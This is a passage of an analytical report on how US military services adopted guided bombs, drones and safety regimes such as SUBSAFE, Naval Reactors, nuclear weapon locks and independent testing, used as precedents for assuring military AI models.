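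If cloud had been the main obstacle, the Air Force should have been eager to buy a bomb that could steer through it. In the late 1980s the Air Force and the Navy both successfully tested kits that did this with inertial guidance, but neither bought them until after the Gulf War. This favours the two explanations that Watts treats as cultural, faith in the F-16 and pilots' pride. Still, the Air Force didn't neglect guided bombs altogether. It produced an improved version from 1976, bought pods for night attacks and adapted a later version for the F-117 stealth aircraft. As Adamsky would expect, in these years it was better at buying guided bombs than at rethinking how to fight with them.

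Watts also offers an explanation that depends less on attitudes, which is that branches adopted guidance more slowly when they could still defend the old method. American submariners took up guided torpedoes soon after 1945, because an unguided one had almost no chance against a submarine that could dive and turn. Tank crews still fire unguided shells, which cover three kilometres in about two seconds, too fast for another tank to get out of the way. Bomber and fighter units could always make up for unguided bombs by sending more aircraft against a bridge. An officer asked to test an AI model also has alternatives, such as trusting the vendor or telling an analyst to check the model's output, and these will look adequate until they fail.

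A few planners won the Air Force over to guided weapons. In 1991 Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula and Colonel John Warden designed the air campaign around them, though most of their service assumed otherwise. By then more than a hundred aircraft could find a target and guide a laser bomb to it. Crews destroyed aircraft inside concrete shelters that most observers had thought nearly bombproof, and after the war the Air Force committed itself to guided weapons. *Weapons* (Mahnken, 2011) credits precision weapons with giving the United States a battlefield edge for twenty years, which dates the edge from 1991 rather than 1972. The Navy took another decade to make the same change. Its carriers had little room for bombs, and its commanders saved their laser kits for a ground offensive that lasted only 100 hours. As late as 2001, about half the laser-guided bombs that naval aircraft dropped on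 air defences in Afghanistan missed, partly because crews had not practised with them.

The process took 23 years from the first combat drop, about as long as the generation in Rosen's model. General Charles Horner, who commanded the 1991 campaign, had flown F-105s over North Vietnam. But nobody had created a promotion pathway for experts in guided bombing, and Horner had risen as a fighter pilot, like the men who resisted the change. Posen's model fits even less well, since no minister forced the change and a civilian Air Force secretary cut the third generation of laser kits in 1985. Service culture best explains the delay. The shock of success in war ended it, whereas such accounts usually feature a defeat or an accident.

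Politicians did help indirectly. Their limits on damage to civilians in North Vietnam ruled out many targets for ordinary bombs, which increased the demand for a weapon that missed less often. In June 1972, crews used laser-guided bombs to destroy the generators of the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant without breaching the dam underneath. A rule against civilian deaths from AI targeting could likewise increase the demand for testing, if commanders believed that testing would let them carry out missions otherwise closed to them.

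### Satellite guidance and the share of guided bombs

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) solved the weather problem. It is a tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb to set coordinates using inertial sensors and GPS. Louis Cerrato, an engineer at Eglin, had pressed for inertially guided bombs since 1985. He met little resistance after laser-guided bombs succeeded in Iraq, and the Air Force and Navy merged their efforts in 1991. Terry Little, the programme manager from 1993, set a firm price ceiling, and the services eventually paid about $21,000 a kit. B-2 bombers first used JDAM in combat in 1999, over Serbia.

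The accuracy figures below come from Watts. They mix slightly different measures, so small differences between them mean little.

| Weapon and occasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unguided bombs, F-105s over North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Half within 500 feet |
| Laser-guided bombs, Southeast Asia, 1969 | 61 per cent direct hits; average miss of 9.6 feet among bombs that guided |
| JDAM, first 22 test drops, 1996 | Half within 34 feet |
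| JDAM from B-2 bombers, Serbia, 1999 | Half within about 13 feet |
| JDAM from several types of aircraft, Afghanistan, 2001–02 | Half within 20 to 23 feet |
| JDAM, Iraq, 2003 | Average miss of about 12 feet, the length of the bomb |

In the 1991 Gulf War, smart bombs made up about a tenth of the munitions used but accounted for nearly 75 per cent of the targets hit, according to the historian Richard Hallion in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smart bombs' move to center stage in US arsenal*. Their share of the munitions was probably closer to 7.5 per cent, since Watts (2006), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions*, counts 17,162 guided weapons and the usual total for the air campaign is around 227,000 munitions. In 2003, about 68 per cent of the 29,199 bombs and missiles that the coalition used against Iraq were guided, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*.

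The number of guided weapons had hardly grown. Watts's total for 2003 is 17,799, and the magazine's figures imply just under 20,000. The number of unguided weapons declined from about 210,000 to about 9,300. The two campaigns differed in length and in the size of the Iraqi army, so doctrine doesn't explain all of that decline. Even so, the decline in unguided weapons is a better sign of adoption than the number of guided ones. Someone measuring the adoption of AI assurance could similarly count the untested models that units stop using, as well as the tests they run.

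### Who found the faults in the bombs

The Air Force handled the reliability of its laser-guided bombs well. It tested two designs, ran a combat trial and kept count of the results. It had expected about 30 per cent of the bombs to fail, but in 1969 only about 15 per cent did. Failures also had limited consequences: the Air Force lost a kit, and the crew might have to return to the target. Crews had already had to attack places like Thanh Hoa repeatedly because unguided bombs were inaccurate, so they had a personal interest in a more accurate weapon.

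JDAM also went through more than a hundred test drops, starting before its first use in combat, but those drops could only test whether the bomb would reach the coordinates it had been given. On 7 May 1999 a B-2 hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with JDAMs, killing three people, because American intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan changed the battery in his GPS device, which then restarted showing his own position. He passed on those coordinates, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. In both cases the bombs worked as designed but had been given the wrong coordinates. Testing a targeting model by itself would miss this kind of error too, so testers need to include the people and devices that supply its data.

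The Army had less success with the same laser technology. Copperhead, its laser-guided artillery shell, could land within centimetres of a target when everything worked, and the Army bought nearly 25,000. But an observer a few kilometres from the target had to hold a laser on it for the last 13 seconds of the shell's flight, and the gunners had to set the shell beforehand to match the pulse of the observer's laser. Units fired only about 90 in the Gulf War. Afterwards, one battalion fired four at a captured Iraqi tank and all missed. Watts blames both the gunners' attachment to firing shells in large numbers and the complexity of the weapon. An outsider would have trouble separating these causes, because officers who distrust a new system may be acting from habit or from experience. Trials with ordinary crews are the best way to find out which.

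People can disagree about how well even a successful weapon worked. The official survey found that F-117 pilots had hit their aim-points with nearly 80 per cent of about 2,000 bombs in 1991. GAO (1997) examined claims by the Defense Department and the manufacturers. According to Watts, it argued that the true figure might be as low as 55 per cent, mostly because it did not accept pilots' reports without good video. Watts thinks GAO was too strict, though he had led the survey's team on the effects of bombing and was defending his own work. He is right that even 55 per cent would have transformed air warfare. But an air force needs to know whether about a fifth or nearly half of its bombs will miss when it plans how many aircraft to send.

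### The Predator before and after Gates

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone that could circle for most of a day and send back video. The Pentagon started it in January 1994 as a demonstration project, meant to get equipment to troops without the usual years of development, and it was flying over Bosnia by summer 1995. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, secured it for his service in 1996, at least partly because he did not want the Army to run it. In 2000 General John Jumper, who led the Air Force's combat aircraft command, decided to arm it. A Predator first fired a missile in flight in February 2001, and Predators were attacking targets in Afghanistan that autumn.

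Rivalry and service leaders therefore explain the early years better than politicians do. In October 2000, at Senator John Warner's urging, Congress passed a law setting a goal that a third of the country's deep-strike aircraft be uncrewed by 2010. Warner thought Americans would no longer accept casualties on the scale of earlier wars. The services fell far short of the goal and faced no penalty for missing it.

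Schneider and Macdonald (2025), in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, ask why aircraft dominate America's unmanned arsenal when munitions once did. In a podcast about the book, they reject as a myth the idea that technology progresses independently of human choices. Coventry (2026), reviewing the book, picks out two beliefs that Schneider and Macdonald say shape what the Pentagon buys. One is that military technology advances in leaps and whoever moves first wins, and the other is that the public will not tolerate losses, so the services should take Americans off the battlefield. Warner's law is a good example of the second. The publisher's summary also lists influential individuals, turning points, lessons from past wars and service culture as causes. With so many causes the account is hard to prove wrong, but the two beliefs are specific enough to be useful. Neither gives an officer much reason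 to mind a crash, because an officer who believes in moving first will see testing as delay, and one who wants to spare pilots achieves that even when a drone is wrecked.

By 2007 commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more drone video than they were getting. Robert Gates, who had become defence secretary the previous December, pressed the Air Force to provide it. In April 2008 he told an audience of Air Force officers that getting more surveillance into the war had been "like pulling teeth", and he set up a task force, reporting to him, to find more. Air Force leaders objected that they were already training crews as fast as they could. In June Gates removed both the service's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. The official reason, a serious one, was careless handling of nuclear weapons, but officers could also see that both men had argued with him about drones. The new chief,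 General Norton Schwartz, had a background in transport and special operations aircraft, not fighters or bombers. The Air Force went from about a dozen round-the-clock drone patrols in 2007 to 50 in 2011.

This expansion strongly supports Posen's model. Gates complained publicly, the service objected, and money and people moved against its wishes. However, the threat came from insurgents killing American troops rather than from a rival power, and Gates relied on his task force rather than a maverick. Generals in the field were also asking for the same thing every day, an advantage that a civilian demanding assurance might lack. Without Fogleman and Jumper, Gates would have had no armed Predator to order in quantity. Civilian pressure explains the scale of the force, and rivalry and demand from the field explain much of the rest.

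### Drone pilots and promotion

At first the Air Force moved trained pilots from other aircraft to Predators, and many regarded it as a punishment. In 2010 it created a separate career field for drone pilots, including officers who had never flown anything else. Rosen would predict trouble if the people doing the new work could not get promoted, and for a while drone pilots were at a disadvantage. GAO found in 2014 that their promotion rate had been below the average for officers at 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006. If they had had the same prospects as other officers, each board would have been roughly a coin toss, and they would have fallen below average at 20 or more boards about once in 1,300 tries.

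The reasons for drone pilots' lower promotion rates are less certain. Air Force officials told GAO that commanders asked to give up pilots for drones had often sent their less competitive ones, who might have struggled for promotion anywhere. Long shifts also left drone pilots little time for the courses that promotion boards look for. Other evidence suggests that drone pilots had low status. In 2013 the Air Force recruited only about 110 of the 179 new drone pilots it wanted. The same year the Pentagon created a medal for drone operators and others who affected combat from a distance. Veterans objected that it ranked above the Bronze Star, and the Pentagon cancelled it within two months. By 2019, more than twenty years after the Predator entered service, GAO was reporting that drone pilots' promotion rates had risen since 2013 to about those of other pilots.

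The new way of fighting spread long before its practitioners had good careers, which counts against Rosen's theory. A defence secretary and a war could keep drones flying even though the Air Force undervalued the officers who flew them. But in 2015 the Air Force had to cut its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because it was losing pilots faster than it could train them, and it began offering large bonuses. A minister could likewise put AI testers to work quickly without waiting for a promotion pathway, but without one they would be harder to keep, and few of those who left would be easy to replace.

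### Who paid when drones crashed

The Predator had not been properly tested before it flew over Bosnia, where two were lost in August 1995 alone. The main operational test took place in 2000. In October 2001 DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons tester, concluded that the Predator was neither effective nor suitable for operations, partly because it had difficulty with bad weather and with locating targets accurately. By then it had been in use for six years and the war in Afghanistan had begun. The Air Force kept flying it and bought more. Rhodes, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, points out that passing its tests does not guarantee a system funding, and the Predator's history suggests that a service may keep funding a system that has failed them.

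Commanders may have been right to ignore the verdict, because a drone that located targets imprecisely could still watch a road all night, and they had nothing else that did. But the faults were real, and by about 2002 the Predator had suffered 32 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with about three for the F-16. The comparison is a little unfair because new aircraft usually crash more often than mature ones. By March 2009 the Air Force had lost 70 Predators in crashes. It blamed 55 on equipment failure, operator error or weather, and only four on enemy fire.

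A crash in Arizona in 2006 shows how the errors could arise. The pilot of a larger version of the drone, owned by the border protection agency, switched to a second console when his own froze. A lever on the second console normally adjusted the camera, but it controlled the fuel once that console was flying the aircraft. He had not checked the lever's position, and it cut off the fuel. The engine stopped and the drone crashed near some houses. In a crewed aircraft, test pilots would probably have complained about such a lever early on, since it could have killed them.

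A drone crash cost a few million dollars and led to an inquiry, but it didn't kill the crew, and crew deaths are often what prompt a service to redesign a cockpit. Reliability still improved as crews gained experience and engineers fixed faults. In 2012 a Bloomberg analysis put the accident rate of the Air Force's three large drones at about nine per 100,000 flight hours, still three times that of its whole fleet. Service culture probably slowed the improvement. The Air Force had its pilots land Predators by hand, using a camera in the nose, while the Army gave its own version automatic landing and let enlisted soldiers fly it.

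### The drone orders of 2025 and 2026

Civilians are pushing again, this time for small, cheap drones like those both sides use in Ukraine. President Trump signed an order on "drone dominance" in June 2025. A month later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones directly and told the services to treat them as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. In 2026 companies competed for more than $1 billion in contracts under the Drone Dominance programme. A Ukrainian firm working with a British partner won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

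Orders like these have fallen short before. The Biden administration's Replicator initiative promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, uses drones to explain why. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and the need for human approval. Replicator ran into several at once. It had no budget of its own, so the services made it use their existing contracts, and committees of officers chose the drones. Units then received the drones without new doctrine for using them.

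Steckler's most revealing example comes from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force teamed drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander reported that missions succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for either working alone. From 2014 the Army paired Apaches with the Shadow drone, but only as a stopgap to replace its old scout helicopters. The Shadow was ageing, slow to launch and unable to fly in some weather that an Apache could, and units started leaving theirs at home. The Army kept the pairing until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the idea. By Steckler's account, the Army resisted new methods and then, once committed, rewarded people for reporting that they worked. This is one well-placed officer's view, based on his service in the unit and on interviews, but it is still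 worrying for assurance, which depends on people reporting bad news to their superiors.

Steckler treats testing as both an obstacle to adoption and worth keeping. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew within about a year of its contract in 2012, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Despite the slow testing, accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to give it up in 2024. The Switchblade, Replicator's main purchase, reached troops quickly, but its early tests had not prepared it for the heavy jamming in Ukraine, and it did poorly there. In May 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74 per cent.

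Ukraine shows how far a force can go without formal testing. It has cut the time needed to approve a new drone from a year or two to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. This approach works when a drone is cheap, a pilot is watching through its camera and the failure is obvious. It would work much less well for a targeting model whose mistakes nobody sees. Some American officers seem to appreciate the difference. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because he did not know how much he could rely on it in combat.

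### How far the comparison goes

Precision bombs and drones gave commanders an advantage with visible results. A general could show a minister a photograph of the fallen span of the Thanh Hoa bridge, or live video of a road in Iraq. AI assurance is meant to reduce failures, so its successes are often invisible. Precision bombing took 19 years after 1972 to change doctrine despite its visible results, so assurance could well take longer without a war or a determined minister behind it.

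Part of AI assurance does resemble these cases. A laser-guided bomb is an ordinary bomb that misses less often, and the Air Force eventually rebuilt its campaigns around that gain in reliability because fewer misses meant more targets destroyed for each aircraft it risked. Testing that makes an AI model hit more of the right targets could spread for the same reason. These cases offer no such precedent for the power to refuse a system. The one clear refusal came from DOT&E in 2001, and the Air Force kept flying the system.

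The laser-guided bomb and the Predator also succeeded eventually, which is why people still study them, so judging the chances of AI assurance from those two cases alone would be too optimistic. Copperhead and the Apache-Shadow pairing show that new methods can go through trials, win official backing and then fade away.

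## Testing the models on safety practices that services adopted

Services have accepted limits on how they use their own submarines, reactors, aircraft and nuclear weapons. A common-sense explanation is that they do so after a highly visible failure that kills their own people and that investigators can trace to a cause. Seven American cases and one British case allow a rough test of this explanation.

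### The Thresher and the warnings before it

On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher*, the US Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint in the engine room probably failed and let in seawater. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to push water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

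The Navy had known for more than two years that such joints were dangerous. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 joints exposed to sea pressure that workers had sealed with a melted silver alloy, and shipyards had no reliable way to check them. According to *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan 1990), a joint of this kind failed on the submarine *Barbel* in November 1960, near her maximum permitted depth. She took on about 18 tons of water in the three minutes before she surfaced. More joints failed on other boats, and in September 1961 the deputy commander of the Atlantic submarine force complained of the failures' "alarming regularity". The Navy's ship design bureau responded with instructions, conferences and studies.

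By the summer of 1962 the Navy had a working test for bad joints. Engineers checked some of the *Thresher*'s joints with ultrasound and replaced the bad ones before setting off explosives near her to test her resistance to shock. Twenty-eight joints failed in those trials, but none that had passed the ultrasound. During the overhaul that followed, Portsmouth Naval Shipyard tested 145 joints and rejected about 14 per cent, which implied that more than 400 of the 3,000 joints were substandard. The yard was behind schedule and had agreed to test only as far as it could without delaying the ship. At the end of November it stopped testing the old joints, and it did not tell the bureau about the results or the decision.

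A known defect and a working test had therefore not been enough to bring about a safety program. The bureau set up the Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, on 3 June 1963, less than two months after the 129 deaths and two days before the court of inquiry held its last session. Congress was also watching. The chairman of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had sent two staff members to sit through the inquiry, both to get the facts the committee was legally obliged to have and to keep other committees from starting their own investigations. The two men thought at first that the Navy might try to whitewash the disaster.

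The court never established exactly what had sunk the *Thresher*, and it blamed no person or group. Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, disputed the court's reconstruction of the last few minutes. The Navy could act anyway because the inquiry had uncovered bad practices that were worth fixing whichever of them had sunk the ship. An inquiry into an AI accident might likewise never establish why a model failed, but it could still find that nobody had tested the version in use.

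### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping the sea out and getting a flooding submarine back to the surface. It doesn't cover fires, weapons, reactors or whether the boat can carry out its mission. Engineers draw a boundary around the structures, pipes and equipment that matter for this purpose, and everything inside it must meet requirements for design, material, fabrication and testing. Workers sign a record of each job, such as a weld form or a pressure-test result. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, no matter who did it or how well.

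Three separate offices then have to agree. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, assembles the evidence. A technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety office audits the people doing the work. Each can stop the certification until the problem is resolved. Eccles, a former chief engineer of the Navy's ship engineering command, calls this a "balanced separation of authorities".

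A submarine can also lose its certification. When mechanics open a system inside the boundary, they must record their work, test the system and sign that they restored it. Inspectors return at fixed intervals to look for wear. An equivalent rule for AI would treat each model update as an opening of the boundary and suspend the model's approval until someone repeated the affected tests.

Captains had a strong reason to want the certificate, because it let them dive deeper again. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive, and it lifted the restrictions as shipyards made the required changes. A service could similarly let an untested AI model sort maintenance records but not select targets. Commanders who wanted to use the model for more tasks would then have a reason to ask for the tests.

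The Navy's submarine safety record since 1963 looks excellent. Sullivan counts sixteen submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and only one in the next forty years. SUBSAFE had not certified that submarine, the *Scorpion*, which was lost in 1968. Orzalli, who once chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, reported that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first fifty years.

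The comparison makes the programme look somewhat better than it should, because most of the sixteen were primitive boats. Between 1945 and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost six or seven in the next forty years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 100. But of the three, one sank after a battery explosion and another after a collision, so only the loss of the *Thresher* was clearly the kind of accident that SUBSAFE exists to prevent. The figures suggest that SUBSAFE worked, but submarines also improved in other ways, and the figures can't show how much of the improvement SUBSAFE caused.

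By the mid-1980s auditors were finding faulty work inside the boundary. A senior review group found complacency "fostered by past success" and engineers who had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had set up an independent safety office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 gave the review more urgency. Since then the Navy has required everyone in the programme to attend annual training, where they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Even so, the programme's reliance on signed records left it open to fraud, and a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on steel for submarine hulls for some thirty years before pleading guilty in 2021.

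### Rickover and the reactors

Rickover had acted on pipe joints before the *Thresher* sank, but only on those he controlled. In September 1961 he ordered yards to replace brazed joints with welded ones where seawater pipes ran through the reactor compartment. That autumn a review found that many X-ray films of Portsmouth's reactor welds were too poor to show whether the welds were sound. Rickover stopped all reactor work at the yard and sent in his own engineers. The yard's commander admitted that films of non-reactor pipe welds in another new submarine also fell short, but thought them good enough to have revealed any major defect. Rickover replied that saltwater pipes mattered to the ship's safety as much as the reactor did. But he had no power to stop non-reactor work, so the Navy continued to build its submarines to two standards.

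Rickover's power over reactors came from holding two jobs. His office, Naval Reactors, belonged to both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear technology. The commission owned the land-based reactors where crews trained, and Rickover answered to it for the reactors' safety, so he could decide who was fit to operate them. Officers could not get a nuclear post at sea without this training. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, by a former deputy manager of the office, a submariner whom Rickover rejected could expect never to command a nuclear submarine. Rickover thus controlled entry to what Rosen calls a promotion pathway. Many admirals disliked him, but when they objected, the commission and its allies in Congress protected him.

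This control strained the submarine force. The chief of naval personnel told the *Thresher* inquiry that the Navy was building missile submarines faster than it could find officers for them. Those who had qualified were overworked, and experienced submariners whom Rickover turned away were becoming discouraged. His interviews were famously abusive. The retired submariner who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book thought the officers Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If so, the Navy's safety record probably owes more to training and inspection than to his choice of officers.

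Strict rules can also create dangers. Rear Admiral John Maurer, who spoke for the submarine fleet, told Congress that Rickover's procedures might have contributed to the loss of the *Thresher*. When the reactor shut down, the crew had to follow a fixed sequence to restart it, and the submarine may have sunk too deep before they could finish. Rickover answered that no sensible operator would follow a routine procedure to his death, and that a captain was free to depart from it in an emergency. He shortened the restart after the accident, though he said he had been working on that for years. Designers of automatic shutdowns for military AI have to consider what happens to a unit that loses the system during a fight.

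Rickover retired in 1982, and President Reagan signed an order that preserved the powers of his post. Congress later made them law. Under the U.S. Code, the president must approve the director, who normally serves for eight years, and an officer in the post is nominated for the rank of full admiral. The code's section *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* also gives the director direct access to the energy secretary. Naval Reactors (2025) still includes the "selection, training, and assignment of personnel" in its description of the mandate. Bowman, then the director, reported in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* that by 2003 the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled more than 128 million miles without a reactor accident.

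The Navy accepted this discipline without first having a fatal reactor accident at sea. Rickover's staff believed that a single serious accident would end the nuclear navy, and they acted on that belief. This is the clearest exception to the common-sense explanation, and the most encouraging one for AI assurance. But the conditions were unusual. The technology was new, so no established branch had its own way of running reactors. A civilian agency shared control of it, and Rickover stayed in charge for 34 years.

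### Naval aviators and the one best way

*The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010) reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 aircrew in 1954, after the Korean War had ended. The aircrew losses were more than four times the *Thresher*'s death toll, yet standard procedures took years to arrive.

Rubel, a former naval aviator, attributes much of the delay to culture. Pilots of propeller aircraft had learned by feel and from an instructor's tips, with few written procedures. They switched easily between types of aircraft because most flew in much the same way. Jets were faster, left less room for error and ran out of fuel sooner. Pilots came to accept the losses as part of the job. One squadron that sent small groups of night fighters to carriers in the early 1950s more or less assumed that it would lose the aircraft. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of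 a book on naval aviation safety mentions a squadron that lost all 22 of its aircraft in one deployment.

In 1953 Captain James Flatley, a war hero, wrote a highly critical report on naval aviation safety. The Navy then trained safety officers for its squadrons, improved its accident investigations and set up units to train new pilots on the type of aircraft they would fly. In 1961 it introduced NATOPS, a system of standard manuals and regular checks for each type of aircraft. Some pilots feared that doing everything "the one best way" would stop them thinking for themselves in an emergency. Rubel suspects that they were also reluctant to give up skills that had marked them as good aviators, much as fighter pilots were with guided bombs. They also did not want to copy the Air Force, whose flight safety directorate had 525 people when the Navy's equivalent had 25.

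Dunn (2011), in *Six Amazing Years*, reports that the Navy cut its rate of major accidents by more than half between 1958 and 1963. Standard procedures were only part of the reason. The Naval Safety Center also credits the angled flight deck, which gave a pilot who missed the wires a clear path to take off again, and a system of lights that guided pilots down to the deck. By its count, losses fell by about a quarter from 1954 to 1956, when the Navy lost 574 aircraft and 406 lives, and NATOPS did not begin until five years later. Rubel thinks the Navy did not match the Air Force's accident rate until 1988.

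Submariners got a safety programme in two months, while aviators waited eight years after Flatley's report for standard manuals, even though far more aviators were dying. This was probably because aviators died one or two at a time. Each crash had its own explanation, often pilot error, so other pilots could conclude that they would have flown better. AI errors may be similarly easy to explain away. If a unit blames each wrong target on the analyst who approved it, nobody will notice that the same model suggested all of them.

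### Locks on nuclear weapons

Peter Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) describes the "always/never" dilemma of nuclear weapons, which should always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Officers worried more about weapons failing in war, while civilians worried more about unauthorized use.

In December 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear weapons in Europe. They saw allied aircraft ready for take-off with American bombs aboard, guarded by a single young American sentry. Harold Agnew, a physicist who travelled with them, knew that engineers at the Sandia laboratory were working on a lock that would keep a weapon from arming without a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Posen's model fits this case well, with civilian scientists supplying the expertise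 he expects from a maverick. But the politicians acted more out of fear of an ally or a rogue officer than out of fear of the enemy.

The order had much less effect on weapons outside Europe. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command set the codes on its missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would never delay a launch, and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, inspectors could have confirmed that every missile had its lock even though the locks would not have stopped an unauthorized user.

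Scott Sagan reported something similar in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers at a base in Montana rigged their new Minuteman missiles so they could launch them without the second control centre that the safety rules required. They did this to be ready for war, as their service had taught them.

Britain's services resisted coded locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's until 1998. In the 1960s the Royal Navy had objected that a coded lock would imply that its officers might disobey orders. The American and British services faced the same danger, but the British services relied on trust between officers and continued to do so, with no politician as insistent as Kennedy. Kier's theory explains this better than Posen's does.

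### Testers whom Congress protected

In 1970 a presidential panel recommended that the Pentagon set up an independent agency to test weapons, because the services were evaluating their own, but the recommendation had little effect. By the early 1980s defence budgets were rising fast, newspapers often reported on weapons that did not work, and members of Congress from both parties had formed a caucus for military reform. In 1983 they got a law passed that created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, so the Pentagon can't easily withhold bad results. The Pentagon opposed the office and left the director's post empty until 1985.

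The law forbids full production of a major weapon until DOT&E has reported on it, but it does not require the report to be favourable, so defence secretaries and the services decide how much a bad report matters. In August 1985 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after it did poorly in tests, although the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. In 2001 the Air Force kept flying the Predator after a bad report. DOT&E also depends on the Pentagon for its staff, and it lost most of them in the 2025 cuts.

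At about the same time, a dispute began over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle with fuel and ammunition packed around them. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the defence secretary's office, wanted to fire real anti-tank weapons at fully loaded Bradleys to see what would happen to the people inside. The Army's laboratory preferred to fire at parts and empty vehicles and calculate the rest. Burton wrote in *The Pentagon Wars* (1993) that testers filled the fuel tanks with water and used weaker warheads. The Army also had a serious argument, that a vehicle that blows up on the first shot leaves engineers with little to measure.

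In 1984 the Air Force ordered Burton to Alaska, but withdrew the order after members of Congress protested. He retired in 1986 when the Air Force tried to move him again. That year Congress passed a law that requires realistic live-fire tests of armoured vehicles and other major systems before full production, unless the defence secretary certifies that testing would be too expensive and impractical. The Army added armour to the Bradley, fitted liners to catch fragments and moved some of the ammunition. It is hard to tell whether these changes saved lives in the 1991 Gulf War, because American fire destroyed 17 of the 20 Bradleys that the Army lost.

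Burton is closer to Posen's maverick than Dowding or Rickover are. He had technical knowledge, and politicians protected him for a while. His career ended, but the law remained in force. A maverick may need only a few years in his post if Congress turns his demand into a statute.

### Patriot in 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq killed two British airmen and an American naval pilot. They are the closest of these cases to AI, because the crews relied on software to identify aircraft and recommend when to fire. In the first, the software classified a Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired because they believed it was coming at them. The British inquiry found that the software's rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the jet's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed, and that the battery was waiting for communications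 gear that would have let it check with other units.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was too automatic and that its operators needed more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such encounters, two shootdowns would be a failure rate of one in a million, and an exercise with 10,000 encounters would have a 99 per cent chance of revealing no failures. Counting successes in realistic trials is unlikely to find a fault that rare, so testers have to look for the conditions that cause it.

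John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its early years, found that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, and that the problem had not been addressed in either the software or the training. Crews had learned drills and come to trust the system without understanding when it might be wrong. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley judged that the Army had done more to improve the equipment than the training. Expertise takes years to develop, and the Army was still reassigning people before they acquired it.

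The failures were public, and three inquiries or studies explained them. But those killed served in another country's air force or in another service, and the investigators blamed a mix of software, equipment, crews and procedures. The Army could repair each piece of equipment without changing how it trained its crews, and changing the training would have cost much more.

### Where to put the power to refuse

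SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors organize technical authority differently. In SUBSAFE, the engineers who set the standards do not answer to the manager who has to deliver the submarine on time. In Naval Reactors, one director is responsible for design, cost, operation and safety, so he acts as a technical authority over shipyards and captains but cannot independently check his own decisions. Bowman defended this arrangement because he thought a separate safety department encourages everyone else to leave safety to it, though he kept a small section of full-time safety analysts as a check on his own staff.

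The second design depends heavily on the character of the director. It suits a technology that one office can control from research to disposal. No office has that control over military AI, because private companies build the models and hundreds of programmes use them. Separation is therefore more practical for AI, provided the authority has its own engineers. Sullivan warned in 2003 that staff cuts were threatening his ability to supervise submarine work, and the Navy had already hired more than 1,000 engineers to replace an ageing workforce.

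NASA's experience shows that knowing about a good design is not enough to get it adopted. Its managers began studying SUBSAFE with the Navy's help in August 2002, six months before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up. The accident board then recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority.

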